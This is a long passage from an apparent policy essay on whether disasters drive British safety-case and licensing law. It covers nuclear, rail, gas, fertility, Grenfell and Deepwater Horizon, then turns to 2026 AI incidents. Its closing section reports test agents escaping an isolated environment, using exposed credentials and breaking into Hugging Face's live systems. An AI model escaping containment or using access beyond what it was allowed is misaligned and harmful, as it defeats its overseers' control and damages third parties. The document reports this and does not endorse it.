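Such a comparison is hard to interpret because the first safety case regulations arrived just as the government was breaking up British Rail. Any improvement in safety might have happened sooner under a single organisation, and any decline might have been due to privatisation. The years after Ladbroke Grove are also hard to interpret because of TPWS, which Maxwell says substantially reduced the risk from trains passing red signals. Passengers died in several accidents between Ladbroke Grove and 2006, but none began with a train passing a red signal. That record is better evidence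 for automatic braking than for moving safety cases to HSE.

In 2006 new regulations replaced railway safety cases to implement a 2004 European directive. A main-line train company now needed a safety certificate, and the organisation in charge of the track needed a safety authorisation. ORR, which had taken over railway safety from HSE that April, issued both.

The new law kept the most important requirement of the old one, that a company could not operate until a regulator had approved its arrangements. Companies still had to assess their risks and run a safety management system, meaning the procedures, responsibilities and checks they used to control danger. They also had to cooperate with the other companies on the network. Certificates and authorisations lasted up to five years, after which the company had to apply again.

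The main change was that a company's application had to show that its safety management system met a set of criteria, instead of arguing that its particular operation was safe enough. The European Union intended to make these criteria similar in every member state. This was still a licensing regime, but the company had less responsibility for making a complete argument of its own.

The 2004 directive was part of a package of laws meant to open national railways to foreign companies and to improve safety. European integration was the main reason British railways stopped using safety cases, which they had adopted because of privatisation. The Ladbroke Grove disaster happened between those two reorganisations and changed who accepted the cases.

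## Other cases that test the pattern

Railway safety cases came from privatisation, but they used a model that the oil industry had adopted after Piper Alpha. Nuclear power, gas supply and fertility treatment are better places to look for a British licensing regime that was created without a disaster. By contrast, ministers adopted safety cases for high-rise housing only after 72 people had died in one block of flats. The Deepwater Horizon blowout killed 11 people in American waters in 2010, but it was the European Union that responded with a law requiring a regulator's acceptance.

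### Windscale and the nuclear licensing Act

Parliament passed a nuclear licensing law in July 1959, after the October 1957 fire at Windscale, in north-west England. Ministers gave reasons other than the fire for the law, and it exempted the organisation whose reactor had burned. Accounts of British nuclear regulation usually start with the fire. Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*, for example, says it led to the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and its nuclear inspectorate. The dates are consistent with that account, since ministers announced the law four months after the fire.

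That organisation was the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority, a state body that used the Windscale reactors to make plutonium for weapons. Graphite surrounded the uranium fuel. Radiation knocked atoms in the graphite out of place, which stored energy, so staff periodically heated the core to release it safely. *A Significant Moment in the Development of Nuclear Liability and Compensation* (Batten, 2011) describes how a second heating that October released the energy faster than they expected. A fuel canister burst, and the uranium caught fire in the cooling air. Filters on the chimney caught much of the radioactive material, but some spread over the surrounding farms. Farmers had to throw away their milk, and the Authority compensated them.

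A committee under Sir William Penney, a member of the Authority's own board, began its inquiry within a week of the fire. It interviewed 37 people in nine days, according to the abstract of its *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile*.

People at the time disagreed about how serious the accident had been. Six weeks later, one peer told the Lords that it had done "no real damage" to "man or beast" (Hansard, 1957). In 1959 the Conservative MP David Price objected to the word "disaster" because, as far as he knew, nobody had died. He wanted to keep the word for events like the great mining accidents. Later estimates suggest that the fallout may have caused a hundred or more cancers, but nobody could have counted them then. Windscale still fits Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event, which includes events that only suggest possible future harm.

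Commercial nuclear power was arriving at the same time. The Queen opened the Authority's power station at Calder Hall in October 1956. The electricity boards were planning their own stations, which raised a problem of liability. A 1954 Act had made the Authority liable without limit for any radioactive damage, even if it had not been negligent. The Authority could rely on public money, but an electricity board had to balance its accounts, and no insurer would cover an unlimited risk.

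Officials and insurers were working on this well before the fire. Batten quotes a letter of November 1956 in which Sir Frank Lee, a senior civil servant, called reactor insurance an "important and difficult problem". *From lobbyists to backstage diplomats* (Kyrtsis and Rentetzi, 2021) explains that insurance companies were forming national pools to share the risk and wanted laws that would define it. By April 1957 almost the whole British insurance market was ready to offer cover. The United States had gone further. The Act that opened nuclear power to private companies there in 1954, three years before Windscale, also created a licensing system for them.

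This shows that some British law on liability was coming anyway, but it is weaker evidence about licensing and inspection. The government had had the power to license atomic energy since 1946, as the Labour MP Sir Frank Soskice reminded the Commons, but had not used it to set up a safety regime. Nuclear Engineering International's *UKAEA's first 50 years* says that an independent inspectorate "had already been proposed" and that the fire hastened it, but doesn't say who proposed it or when.

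The sequence in early 1958 suggests that the fire had some influence. Committees under Sir Alexander Fleck had just reported on the Authority's organisation and safety arrangements. On 27 January the Labour MP Arthur Palmer asked whether ministers were considering an independent inspectorate for all nuclear establishments. Reginald Maudling, answering for the government, said only that the Authority should study the safety report first (Hansard (1958)). Two weeks later another minister, Sir Ian Horobin, announced "a system of licensing and inspection" for reactors outside the Authority. He did not mention Windscale, but he told MPs that the insurance market was ready to provide cover (Hansard (1958)). Ministers are very unlikely to have worked all this out in two weeks.

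Lord Mills, the minister of power, introduced the Bill in the Lords that November. To explain the government's reasons, he pointed to the power stations under construction and to a privately owned research reactor that had just started up at Aldermaston (Hansard, 1958). He said it was in everyone's interest to define the owners' obligations without delay. He cited the Windscale accident to defend the Bill's £5 million limit on liability, noting that claims from the accident had come to less than £100,000.

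When the Bill reached the Commons, Maudling pointed to gaps in the existing law. He argued that the old licensing power could not give regular assurance that reactors were safe, and that it was unclear what a private owner would owe to anyone injured by a reactor (Hansard (1959)). Ministers who were promoting nuclear power had good reason not to dwell on a fire in a state reactor, so the fire may have influenced the Bill even though they did not mention it.

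The Authority's exemption from licensing is more telling. Mills said that its experimental work would need a much larger inspectorate, staffed by people as expert as its own scientists. The Authority was also carrying out Fleck's recommendations, and the prime minister would direct it to follow the licensing department's codes as far as practicable. In July 1958 Horobin had described the Fleck reforms and the licensing law as separate steps (Hansard, 1958). The government therefore responded directly to the fire by reforming the Authority from within, while licensing dealt with the new owners. The exemption lasted until the 1990s.

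Some peers used Windscale as an argument against the Bill. One said the accident had exposed "a very serious state of affairs", and that it was too early to license private enterprise on a wide scale while so many hazards were still unmeasured (Hansard (1958)). Lord Silkin, a former Labour minister, could not see which private undertakings the Bill was for.

By the Bill's final Commons debate, in July 1959, Palmer thought that it "certainly had to come" because of the progress of nuclear technology (Hansard (1959)). The Act took effect on 1 April 1960, two and a half years after the fire. Commercial reactors would probably have led to a law of this kind anyway, as they had in the United States. The fire probably brought the law forward and made an independent inspectorate harder to refuse. Windscale is therefore a counterexample to the strong claim only if one accepts a judgement about what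 would have happened without the fire.

### Gas supply and competition

The gas regulations of 1996 are a clearer counterexample, because no explosion prompted them. They prohibit a company from conveying gas through a network until HSE has accepted its safety case.

In 1968, a gas explosion brought down a corner of Ronan Point, a new tower block in east London, and killed four people. Another killed eight in a block of flats in Putney in 1985. The Ronan Point explosion led to new rules for designing tall blocks, but after neither explosion did the government require an accepted safety case from the company supplying the gas.

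The change came when the government decided to let other companies compete with British Gas for household customers. HSC studied what this would mean for safety and published its report jointly with the energy minister, Tim Eggar. According to Hansard's *Gas safety*, the aim was to maintain British Gas's safety record and if possible improve on it. Eggar welcomed the proposals as a framework that could respond to "the unfolding impact of liberalisation".

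Competition created a danger because all the companies would use the same pipes. British Gas had been able to balance supply and demand across the whole system. Once several companies were putting gas in, a shortfall by one could lower the pressure in homes that bought from another. Low pressure can put out the flame in a boiler or cooker, and on an older appliance unburnt gas may flow into the room when the pressure recovers. Somebody therefore had to be responsible for preventing shortages and deciding whose supply to cut first if one happened. The regulations gave this job to a network emergency co-ordinator, who also needed an accepted safety case.

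HSC had reasoned similarly about the railways. Ministers again adopted HSC's proposals "without modifications", according to the *Gas Safety (Management) Regulations 1996*. They made the regulations on 4 March 1996 and brought most of them into force on 1 April. That month, the first households, in south-west England, could choose another gas supplier.

A safety case under these regulations only has to cover risks from the gas itself. HSE's *Submitting gas transporter safety cases* states that a company cannot treat the regulator's silence as consent, although some other British rules on services allow this. The regulations still apply, with amendments that took effect in 2023.

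Several things made it easier to legislate for gas without a disaster. HSC already had a working model from the oil and rail industries, so it did not have to persuade anyone to try a new kind of law. The government also had a strong reason to act, because a serious explosion soon after it ended the monopoly could have discredited the whole policy. The new companies needed the government's permission to enter the market, so they were in a poor position to object to a safety condition.

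### Fertility treatment and embryo research

The debate over fertility treatment started with a success, the healthy birth of Louise Brown in Oldham on 25 July 1978. She was the first baby born through in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body and transfer the embryo to the womb. IVF also made it possible to keep human embryos in a laboratory and do research on them, and no British law dealt specifically with either activity.

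Four years later the government asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to consider the subject. Its *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984) recommended a statutory authority to license infertility treatment and embryo research. It also recommended making unlicensed embryo research a crime and banning anyone from keeping an embryo alive outside the body for more than 14 days after fertilisation. Around that point the first trace of the future spine appears, and an embryo can no longer split into twins. Three of the committee's 16 members dissented because they opposed all research on embryos.

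The committee thought people were uneasy about how fast the science was moving and wanted "some principles or other" to govern it. It was not reacting to a series of injured patients. Members who disagreed about the moral status of an embryo could still agree that the law should set limits and that somebody should enforce them.

Parliament came close to passing a ban instead. Enoch Powell, then an Ulster Unionist MP, introduced a Bill that would have ended embryo research by allowing doctors to create or keep an embryo only to help a particular woman have a child. In February 1985 the Commons gave it a second reading by 238 votes to 66. Opponents stopped it only by using up the available parliamentary time.

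The threat gave scientists more to gain from regulation. Without a law they were free to do research, but a future Parliament might ban it. Licensing would restrict their work but give it a secure legal basis. Later in 1985 the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a Voluntary Licensing Authority, which inspected clinics and approved research projects under rules close to Warnock's. It had no legal power over clinics that refused to take part, but it gave ministers several years of evidence that licensing could work.

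The government moved slowly. It consulted again in 1986 and published its plans in 1987, leaving Parliament to choose between banning research and allowing it under licence. In April 1990 the Commons voted for research by 364 to 193. Doctors in London had just reported the first pregnancies from embryos they had tested for a serious inherited disease, so researchers could point to a practical benefit. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act, which became law on 1 November 1990, made it a crime to create, keep or use an embryo outside the body without a licence. The new authority took over licensing in August 1991.

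Parliament passed the 1990 Act 12 years after the first IVF birth and six years after the Warnock report. Moral controversy kept the subject on the agenda throughout, and the near success of Powell's Bill gave scientists a reason to campaign for regulation. One could call Louise Brown's birth a focusing event, but only by stretching the term well beyond disasters like Flixborough and Piper Alpha. The birth was sudden and famous, and some people saw it as a sign of harm to come. The 1990 Act refutes the claim that a licensing regime needs a disaster.

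It is less clear how far the example applies to other technologies. Opponents of embryo research objected to the research itself, so they did not need an accident to make their case. People who worry about a reactor or a chemical plant mostly object to the risk of an accident, and they find it harder to hold Parliament's attention while there are no accidents.

### Grenfell Tower and high-rise housing

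On 14 June 2017 a fire started in a fridge-freezer in a fourth-floor flat at Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block in west London. It spread to the outside of the building, where a recent refurbishment had added cladding panels with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. The fire service at first told many residents to stay in their flats, which is safe only if the building keeps a fire in the flat where it started. The fire killed 72 people.

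A smaller fire had already exposed some of these problems in 2009, when six people died at Lakanal House, a block of flats in south London. There, too, the flames spread over the outside of the building. In 2013 the coroner asked the government to review its guidance on fire safety in building design, especially the part on external walls. The government had not completed the review when Grenfell burned. But the coroner had asked for clearer guidance, not for a system in which a landlord must satisfy a regulator that a block is safe.

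That idea came from Dame Judith Hackitt, an engineer who had chaired HSE for more than eight years. Six weeks after the fire, ministers appointed her to review building regulations and fire safety. Her final report, *Building a Safer Future* (2018), described a system in which nobody was clearly responsible for the safety of a whole building and companies competed by cutting corners. She recommended requiring whoever was responsible for an occupied high-rise block to present a safety case to a regulator at regular intervals. She knew the model well from HSE's work on oil platforms and chemical plants. Her proposal would have covered residential blocks of ten storeys or more.

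The Building Safety Act became law on 28 April 2022, nearly five years after the fire. Its regime for occupied buildings applies in England to blocks with at least two homes that are 18 metres tall or have seven storeys, so it covers more buildings than Hackitt had proposed. There are about 12,500 of them. The law works differently for new and existing blocks:

- A developer needs approval from the Building Safety Regulator before starting construction and a completion certificate before anyone moves in. This is a licensing regime in the full sense.
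- The owner or manager of an occupied block has to register it, assess the risks of fire and structural collapse, take all reasonable steps to control them and write a safety case report. The regulator calls in these reports over several years and issues a certificate if it is satisfied.

An existing block does not need the certificate to stay occupied. If the regulator is not satisfied, it can order improvements, prosecute, or ask a tribunal to put someone else in charge of the building's safety. The safety case for an occupied block is therefore closer to the reports that CIMAH required of chemical sites than to an offshore safety case. The regimes differ because HSE could tell an oil company to stop production on a platform, but refusing to accept the case for a block of flats would mean rehousing hundreds of people.

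The main duties for occupied blocks took effect in January 2024, and in 2026 the regulator was still working through the first round of certificates. Approving new construction had caused more trouble. Decisions that should have taken 12 weeks often took much longer, and builders complained that the regulator was delaying badly needed homes. The regulator blamed some of the delay on poor applications, but it was also short of specialists. In January 2026 the government moved it out of HSE and made it a separate body. Ministers called this a step towards the single construction regulator that the public inquiry into the fire had recommended in 2024.

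Grenfell is the clearest British case since Piper Alpha of a disaster leading to a new safety case law. The Lakanal House fire had killed six people in similar circumstances without leading to one. The number of deaths at Grenfell mattered, and so did the discovery that hundreds of other blocks had the same type of cladding, which meant that ministers could not treat the fire as a problem with one building. But the new law probably required a safety case because Hackitt was appointed to lead the review. Another reviewer might have asked for stricter rules on materials and more inspectors. The government did ban combustible materials in the outside walls of new tall blocks in 2018, long before the Act.

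### Deepwater Horizon and the law on two continents

On 20 April 2010 gas and oil burst out of a well BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico. The explosion and fire killed 11 people on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig BP had hired from Transocean, and the rig sank two days later. The well leaked oil for 87 days and caused the largest accidental marine oil spill in history.

Companies in the United States already needed government approval for a drilling programme and a permit for each well, and BP had both. But the government did not require companies to present an overall argument that a particular rig and well were safe. Its inspectors mainly checked whether equipment met detailed rules, much as the Department of Energy's inspectors had done on Piper Alpha.

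The regulator had been considering a different approach for almost 20 years. In 1991 it suggested that companies should have safety management programmes covering things like analysing hazards, managing changes and training staff. The industry wrote a voluntary standard instead. In June 2009 the regulator proposed making four parts of such a programme compulsory, and companies objected that the voluntary system was working. In October 2010, less than six months after the blowout, the regulator made the whole industry standard compulsory.

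This rule requires a company to have a safety management programme and arrange audits of it, but the regulator does not have to accept the programme before the company starts work.

President Obama had meanwhile appointed a national commission to investigate. Its report, *Deep Water*, examined how Britain and Norway regulated their oil industries and how Britain had changed its system after Piper Alpha. It recommended that the United States add a risk-based approach specific to each installation, "similar to the 'safety case' approach in the North Sea". The report appeared in January 2011, three months after the new rule. By then the government had met the immediate demand for action, and Congress did not enact the commission's main safety proposals.

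Timing was probably the main reason for the American choice. A draft rule was ready and the regulator could finish it under its existing powers, while safety cases would have required a new system and perhaps a new Act. Staffing mattered too. The commission found that the regulator lacked the money and expertise to oversee even the existing rules, and judging a safety case takes more skill than checking equipment against a list. In 2011 the American law professor Rena Steinzor gave similar reasons for not importing safety cases. She also doubted that a system that depends on confidential discussions between companies and officials would suit a country where the public expects to see and challenge regulators' decisions.

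Britain had faced similar problems in 1990, when its offshore regulator was also short of inspectors, and it solved them by paying for more inspectors. The difference was partly political, because Wakeham's government had a majority in Parliament and he could accept all of Lord Cullen's recommendations on the day they appeared. An American president cannot promise that Congress will pass anything, and by January 2011 the president's opponents controlled the House of Representatives.

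The European Union moved more slowly but went further. The accident had not happened in its waters, but in 2010 the European Commission began to review whether a similar one could. It found that national rules varied widely and that some countries with little offshore industry had little regulation of it. In October 2011 it proposed a regulation, which would have applied directly in every member state. Britain and its oil industry objected that replacing a mature system with new European rules could make the North Sea less safe. The EU settled on a directive, which lets each country write its own law to reach the required result.

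The Offshore Safety Directive, adopted in June 2013, requires the operator of an installation to write a report on major hazards. The operator may not start or continue production until the national authority has accepted the report. These rules largely match the British system of 1992, and the countries with the largest offshore industries, including Britain, already had similar ones. The directive was easier to pass because it required only modest changes from those countries. Britain still had to replace its safety case regulations in 2015, mainly to cover major harm to the environment as well as to people.

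## What the cases show about whether a disaster is needed

The table lists the main cases in date order, with the time from each disaster or other trigger to the law that followed. For instance, ministers made the offshore regulations in November 1992, four years and four months after the Piper Alpha fire of July 1988.

| Trigger | Deaths | Proposal or model already available | Resulting law | Acceptance or licence required? | Time from trigger to law |
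|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windscale fire, October 1957 | None known at the time | American licensing Act of 1954 | Nuclear licensing Act, July 1959 | Yes, but not for the Atomic Energy Authority | 1 year 9 months |
| Flixborough explosion, June 1974 | 28 | Robens committee's selective licensing, 1972 | CIMAH, 1984 | No | About 10 years |
| First IVF birth, July 1978 | None | None until the Warnock report, 1984 | Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act, November 1990 | Yes | 12 years 3 months |
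| Piper Alpha fire, July 1988 | 167 | CIMAH safety reports | Offshore safety case regulations, November 1992 | Yes | 4 years 4 months |
| Clapham collision, December 1988 | 35 | None for licensing a railway operator | No licensing law | – | – |
| Rail privatisation plan, July 1992 | None | Offshore safety cases | Railway safety case regulations, February 1994 | Yes | 1 year 7 months |
| Household gas competition, announced December 1993 | None | Offshore and railway safety cases | Gas safety regulations, March 1996 | Yes | 2 years 3 months |
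| Ladbroke Grove collision, October 1999 | 31 | Existing railway safety cases | New railway safety case regulations, December 2000 | Yes, now always from HSE for train companies | 1 year 3 months |
| Deepwater Horizon blowout, April 2010 (United States) | 11 | Industry's voluntary standard and a draft rule | Compulsory safety management rule, October 2010 | No | Just under 6 months |
| Deepwater Horizon blowout, April 2010 (European Union) | 11, none in EU waters | British offshore safety cases | Offshore Safety Directive, June 2013 | Yes | 3 years 2 months |
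| Grenfell Tower fire, June 2017 | 72 | Safety cases in other industries | Building Safety Act, April 2022 | Yes for new blocks, no for occupied ones | 4 years 10 months |

Some of the starting dates are debatable. The railway interval starts in the month ministers said they were asking HSC to study privatisation, and the gas interval starts with the announcement that British Gas would lose its household monopoly. The fertility treatment interval would fall from 12 years to about six if it started with the Warnock report instead of the first birth.

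### A disaster is not necessary

The laws on gas supply and fertility treatment refute the claim that licensing needs a disaster, because no accident prompted either of them.

The gas and railway rules copied the offshore ones, which followed a disaster. This supports only the much weaker claim that *some* industry must have had a disaster first, a condition any new industry can now meet by copying existing rules. Even that claim doesn't explain the embryo law, which came from a moral dispute.

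*Recalibrating risk* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) gives an American example from outside safety law. No crisis preceded the Acid Rain Program of 1990, which limited pollution from power stations. Windscale is less useful here because nobody can be sure what would have happened without the fire.

### A disaster is not enough

Flixborough and Clapham did not lead to licensing, and neither did Deepwater Horizon in the United States. British ministers kept their existing offshore arrangements after the Alexander Kielland capsized in 1980.

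The number of deaths in a disaster is a poor predictor of the legal response. Clapham killed more people than Flixborough or Ladbroke Grove, but it led to no licensing law. None of the Deepwater Horizon deaths occurred in European waters, yet the EU responded with a stricter law than the United States did.

These are too few cases to measure how much severity matters. A larger study, *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021), covered 85 countries over eight years. It compared the frequency of natural hazards such as floods and earthquakes, and their severity in deaths, economic losses and people affected, with changes in each country's policy for reducing disaster risk. After allowing for differences in income, it found that neither frequency nor severity was generally associated with better policy.

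This is good evidence against an automatic link between harm and reform, but it bears only indirectly on licensing, because an earthquake has no operator to license or blame. An average over 85 countries can also hide a few that learned a great deal.

### A disaster can speed up a waiting proposal

Disasters have a better record of moving proposals that were already waiting. One example is the American Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938. Its first version went to the Senate in June 1933, to replace an obsolete 1906 law. *Part II*, a history by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), says that reformers' demands included quality standards for food, factory inspections and a ban on false claims for medicines. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) explains that most arguments over the bill were settled by 1937, but it was stuck in Congress.

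That autumn more than 100 people died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide. The manufacturer had dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The law did not require anyone to test a new medicine for toxicity before selling it. Officials could act only because "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol, which it did not. According to MDDUS's *Drugs that will take little lives*, the manufacturer would have committed no crime if it had called the product a "solution".

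Congress redrafted the bill to require manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before selling it, and President Roosevelt signed it on 25 June 1938, about eight months after the first deaths. The deaths therefore hastened the law and made it stricter. Even then, a company could start selling a drug if FDA raised no objection within a set period, normally 60 days. Congress did not require FDA's explicit approval until 1962, after thalidomide.

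The waiting times before and after a disaster give a rough idea of its effect:

| Proposal | Wait before the disaster | From disaster to law |
|---|---|---|
| American drug bill, June 1933 | About 4 years | About 8 months |
| Goal-setting offshore rules in Britain, March 1980 | 8 years 4 months | 4 years 4 months |
| Safety management programmes for American offshore oil, 1991 | About 19 years | Just under 6 months |

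In all three cases the law came faster after the disaster. Some of this speed-up might have happened anyway. The drug bill could have passed within a year or two, since most of the arguments were over, and the American oil regulator had already proposed compulsory rules in 2009. These proposals are also well known partly because they succeeded. A fair test would include proposals that stayed stalled after a disaster.

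Flixborough did not lead to selective licensing, and even the weaker requirement for safety reports took ten years. Balleisen (2014) warned in *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* that regulatory change after a crisis often takes a decade or more, because it is hard to work out what caused the crisis and to design a response. In the United States, Deepwater Horizon sped up the rule that was ready but did little to bring in the stricter safety case.

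Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, re-examined the drug case because they thought scholars had accepted the link between tragedy and regulation without enough scrutiny. They drew on the papers of the FDA, congressional committees and the American Medical Association. As Balleisen and his co-authors note, Carpenter and Sin warned that the fact that a law followed a tragedy does not explain how one led to the other. The elixir deaths could have led to the law by angering voters, or by giving officials who already wanted more power a better argument. In his report on the deaths, the agriculture secretary presented them as avoidable and called for a new law, which fits either explanation.

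### Why studying only successful laws misleads

Histories of safety law usually start with a law and trace its cause. This leaves out disasters that led to no new law, so it makes disasters seem more likely to change the law than they are.

In a hypothetical set of 60 dangerous industries, 50 have a disaster, and governments license ten of them. The other ten have no disaster, and governments license two. Governments license 20 per cent of each group, so disasters make no difference in this example. But someone who studies only the 12 licensed industries will find that ten of them, or 83 per cent, had a disaster first, and may wrongly conclude that disasters cause licensing.

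Researchers can test whether a disaster is necessary by checking licensing regimes for any that began without one, and whether it is sufficient by checking disasters for any that didn't lead to a regime. To find out whether disasters make licensing more likely, they also need to study industries that had neither a disaster nor licensing, which historians rarely write about.

Balleisen and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their book, which covers oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes in the United States, Europe and Japan. They chose cases where some change in regulation typically did follow, and studied how regulation changes after a crisis without trying to measure how often it does. They mention mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy as crises that perhaps produced no significant change.

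Some of the 11 rows in the table are famous disasters, and others were included because they looked like exceptions, so the rows are not a random sample. They can disprove a claim that something always or never happens, but the proportion that ended in licensing is not meaningful.

### Kingdon's policy window and Piper Alpha

If a disaster is neither necessary nor sufficient, something else must help determine when a law passes. John Kingdon, an American political scientist, offered the best-known account in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He based it on 247 interviews with people working on American health and transport policy between 1976 and 1979.

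Kingdon thought that problems, proposals and politics develop largely separately. Officials and the public come to see some conditions as problems, often because of a disaster or a worrying statistic. Specialists work on proposals, sometimes for years before anyone in power is interested. Politics shifts with elections, the public mood and pressure from organised groups. A law becomes possible when all three meet, a short opportunity that Kingdon called a policy window. Someone still has to link the proposal to the problem before attention moves elsewhere.

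In 1980, offshore safety had two of the three. Burgoyne's committee had proposed changes and the capsizing of the Alexander Kielland had made the problem hard to miss, but nobody forced the government to reconsider its arrangements.

Piper Alpha showed the problem again and also changed the politics. Ministers could not treat it as another country's accident, and they had promised in advance to carry out Lord Cullen's recommendations. The oil companies and the Labour opposition both favoured reform, so ministers faced little pressure to weaken it.

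CIMAH was the model for the offshore regime. HSE already had staff who could judge a chemical company's safety report, and Barrell wrote that HSE would use this experience when deciding whether to accept offshore cases. When his division drafted the rules on safety management, it also drew on onshore practice, including a guide that an HSE advisory unit had published in 1991. Cullen had to add the requirements that operators demonstrate safety and that the regulator accept their cases, but he did not have to invent the whole system after the disaster.

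Cullen's inquiry also linked its proposal, the safety case, to what it saw as the underlying weakness, which was how the company managed safety. Without that diagnosis, the fire could have led only to better valves and more lifeboats. Once ministers had accepted the proposal, HSE had a specific system to build.

The window stayed open longer than one might expect from Kingdon's theory. Margaret Thatcher announced her resignation as prime minister ten days after the Cullen report, and there was a general election in April 1992. Ministers still made the regulations that November. Their public commitment to all 106 recommendations probably helped, because any minister who dropped one would have had to explain why.

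A weakness of Kingdon's account is that whenever a law passes, one can look back and say that a window must have been open. The account is more useful for explaining why a law did not pass, when it identifies what was missing. After the Alexander Kielland disaster, the political conditions were missing. After Clapham, the problem was plain and ministers were paying attention, but Hidden did not propose licensing the railway's operator.

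### Attention does not always become law

Birkland's research deals with an earlier step, how a disaster gains attention. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998) examined natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most focusing events changed the main issues on the agenda in their field. These events could also bring interest groups into the debate, some trying to widen the issue and others to contain it.

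In lecture slides published by MIT OpenCourseWare, he lists what should increase attention to a disaster: media coverage, damage and deaths, the area or number of people affected, the number of participants in the discussion, and their attitude to existing policy. This model worked better for earthquakes than for hurricanes, because there was more politics around earthquakes. He also found that in congressional hearings about earthquakes, witnesses who discussed a specific event mostly talked about disaster relief, while those who did not mostly talked about the national programme for reducing earthquake hazards.

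This matters for licensing because licensing is a form of prevention. A disaster may get people talking about a subject without getting them to discuss how to prevent the next one. After Piper Alpha, a judge spent two years examining how to prevent another disaster and then gave ministers his recommendations.

Recent work on climate disasters finds a similar gap between public beliefs and policy. Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet (2025), in *The impact of climate disasters on climate action*, build on earlier evidence that unexpected disasters make the public more concerned about climate change but do not change policymakers' attitudes. Galanis (2026) calls this gap the "attention–policy translation failure" and models it. In the model, people who see a vivid flood treat it as strong evidence of climate change and want more done to limit it. But the same flood can shift the government's priorities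 and use up its resources, which may slow efforts to limit climate change.

Public attention may also be harder to hold than it was in 1988. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* argues that misinformation and political polarisation have weakened the effect of focusing events, using the COVID-19 pandemic as its main example. A pandemic lasts for years and affects everybody, so it is an imperfect guide to what happens after a single explosion. Capano, Mastroianni and Profeti (2026) reviewed the literature on crises and policy change and found recurring patterns in how governments respond. They present their review as a foundation for systematic comparison, much of which remains to be done.

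### What the successful cases had in common

Most of the disasters that led to acceptance had a known cause, a company that could be held responsible, an authoritative inquiry and a regulator ready to take on the work. The industry usually accepted the change too. But Clapham met nearly all of these conditions and did not lead to licensing, so it helps to look at how each condition worked.

An inquiry could recommend a major change to the law without being certain of the physical cause. Cullen could identify only the most likely cause of the leak on Piper Alpha, yet he recommended a far bigger legal change than Hidden, who had traced the Clapham crash to one wire.

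A safety case is much easier to require when there is an identifiable operator, because somebody has to write it and answer for it. One company ran Piper Alpha, and one controlled the railway's signals. At Grenfell Tower, Hackitt found that nobody was clearly responsible for a whole building. Parliament still legislated, but it first had to decide who would hold the duty.

An existing regulator saves time but is not essential. Ministers were able to change the railway rules 15 months after Ladbroke Grove because HSE was already assessing Railtrack's safety case. Before the nuclear and fertility laws, there was no established inspectorate to take on the work, so the government had to create one.

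Support from industry and scientists, respectively, made it easier to introduce safety case acceptance offshore and licensing for embryo research. American oil companies, by contrast, objected in 2009 even to compulsory safety management.

The clearest difference between the British cases is what the official adviser recommended after the trigger. Cullen recommended acceptance after Piper Alpha, HSC recommended it for the railways and gas, and the Warnock committee recommended licences for embryo research. All four recommendations became law. After Flixborough, the expert committee left a general licence out of its strategy, and Hidden did not recommend one for the railway. Neither industry got one at that point. Hackitt is a partial exception, because occupied blocks can stay open without a certificate.

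This does not prove that advisers decide the outcome, because HSC worked closely with ministers and may have recommended what it knew they would accept. A recommendation also needs someone with the power to carry it out. British ministers could make regulations under section 15 of the 1974 Act, whereas the American commission's proposal for safety cases probably depended on Congress.

Balleisen gives a similar list of what separates significant change from cosmetic change. It includes how severe the harm is and whether there are clear villains and victims, but also how much work the government had already put into stalled reforms and how close the crisis feels to people elsewhere. A distant crisis can feel close, as when European officials reacted to a blowout in the Gulf of Mexico because companies were drilling in European waters too.

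### Structural change as a rival trigger

The railway and gas laws followed changes in how those industries were organised, and both arrived faster than the offshore safety case did after Piper Alpha. The arrival of commercial nuclear power was probably a third such change, though its effect is harder to separate from that of the Windscale fire. In Kingdon's terms, politics opened the policy window in these cases, and the government itself set the date.

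A planned reorganisation gives ministers a deadline, because they need safety rules before the new companies start work. They can also make safety a condition of entry, as they did for gas, without taking away anything the companies already have. After a disaster, the regulator has to impose new duties on companies that are already operating and may have to close some of them.

A new division of responsibility explains the gas and railway safety case laws better than private ownership alone. When the government sold British Gas in 1986, it left the company with a monopoly over household supply. The government did not require an accepted safety case until ten years later, when several companies were about to share the same pipes. The railway requirement also came when control was about to be divided.

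Remembering only the reorganisations that led to licensing would repeat the mistake of remembering only the disasters that did. In an industry without a ready model or a body like HSC, a new market might not have produced a licensing law so quickly. Still, a reorganisation gives reformers an opportunity they can anticipate. British offshore oil had no such opportunity in the eight years after Burgoyne reported, and his main proposals were not adopted until after Piper Alpha.

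## The AI incidents of 2026 compared with the British disasters

As of mid-November 2026, no AI accident was known to have killed people on the scale of Flixborough or Piper Alpha, or to have caused a comparable loss. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September, warned in a Toronto lecture that AI could escape human control within three years and that many people could die, according to Fakti.bg's *Paul Christiano*.

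Reason's *AI is already killing people* (2026) argues the opposite, on the grounds that armed forces use AI software for surveillance and targeting. But those deaths result from deliberate attacks, so they raise different questions from an explosion at a chemical works. The closest AI equivalent to an industrial accident in 2026 was a series of computer break-ins by models that their developers were testing.

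### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran them as agents, with each copy using software tools and working through a task by itself. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability, and relied on an isolated test environment to keep them off the internet.

After agents got out on 8 July, they found login credentials that users of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had left exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the company's live systems. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that nobody intended this and that one of the models was a research prototype it had never planned to release.

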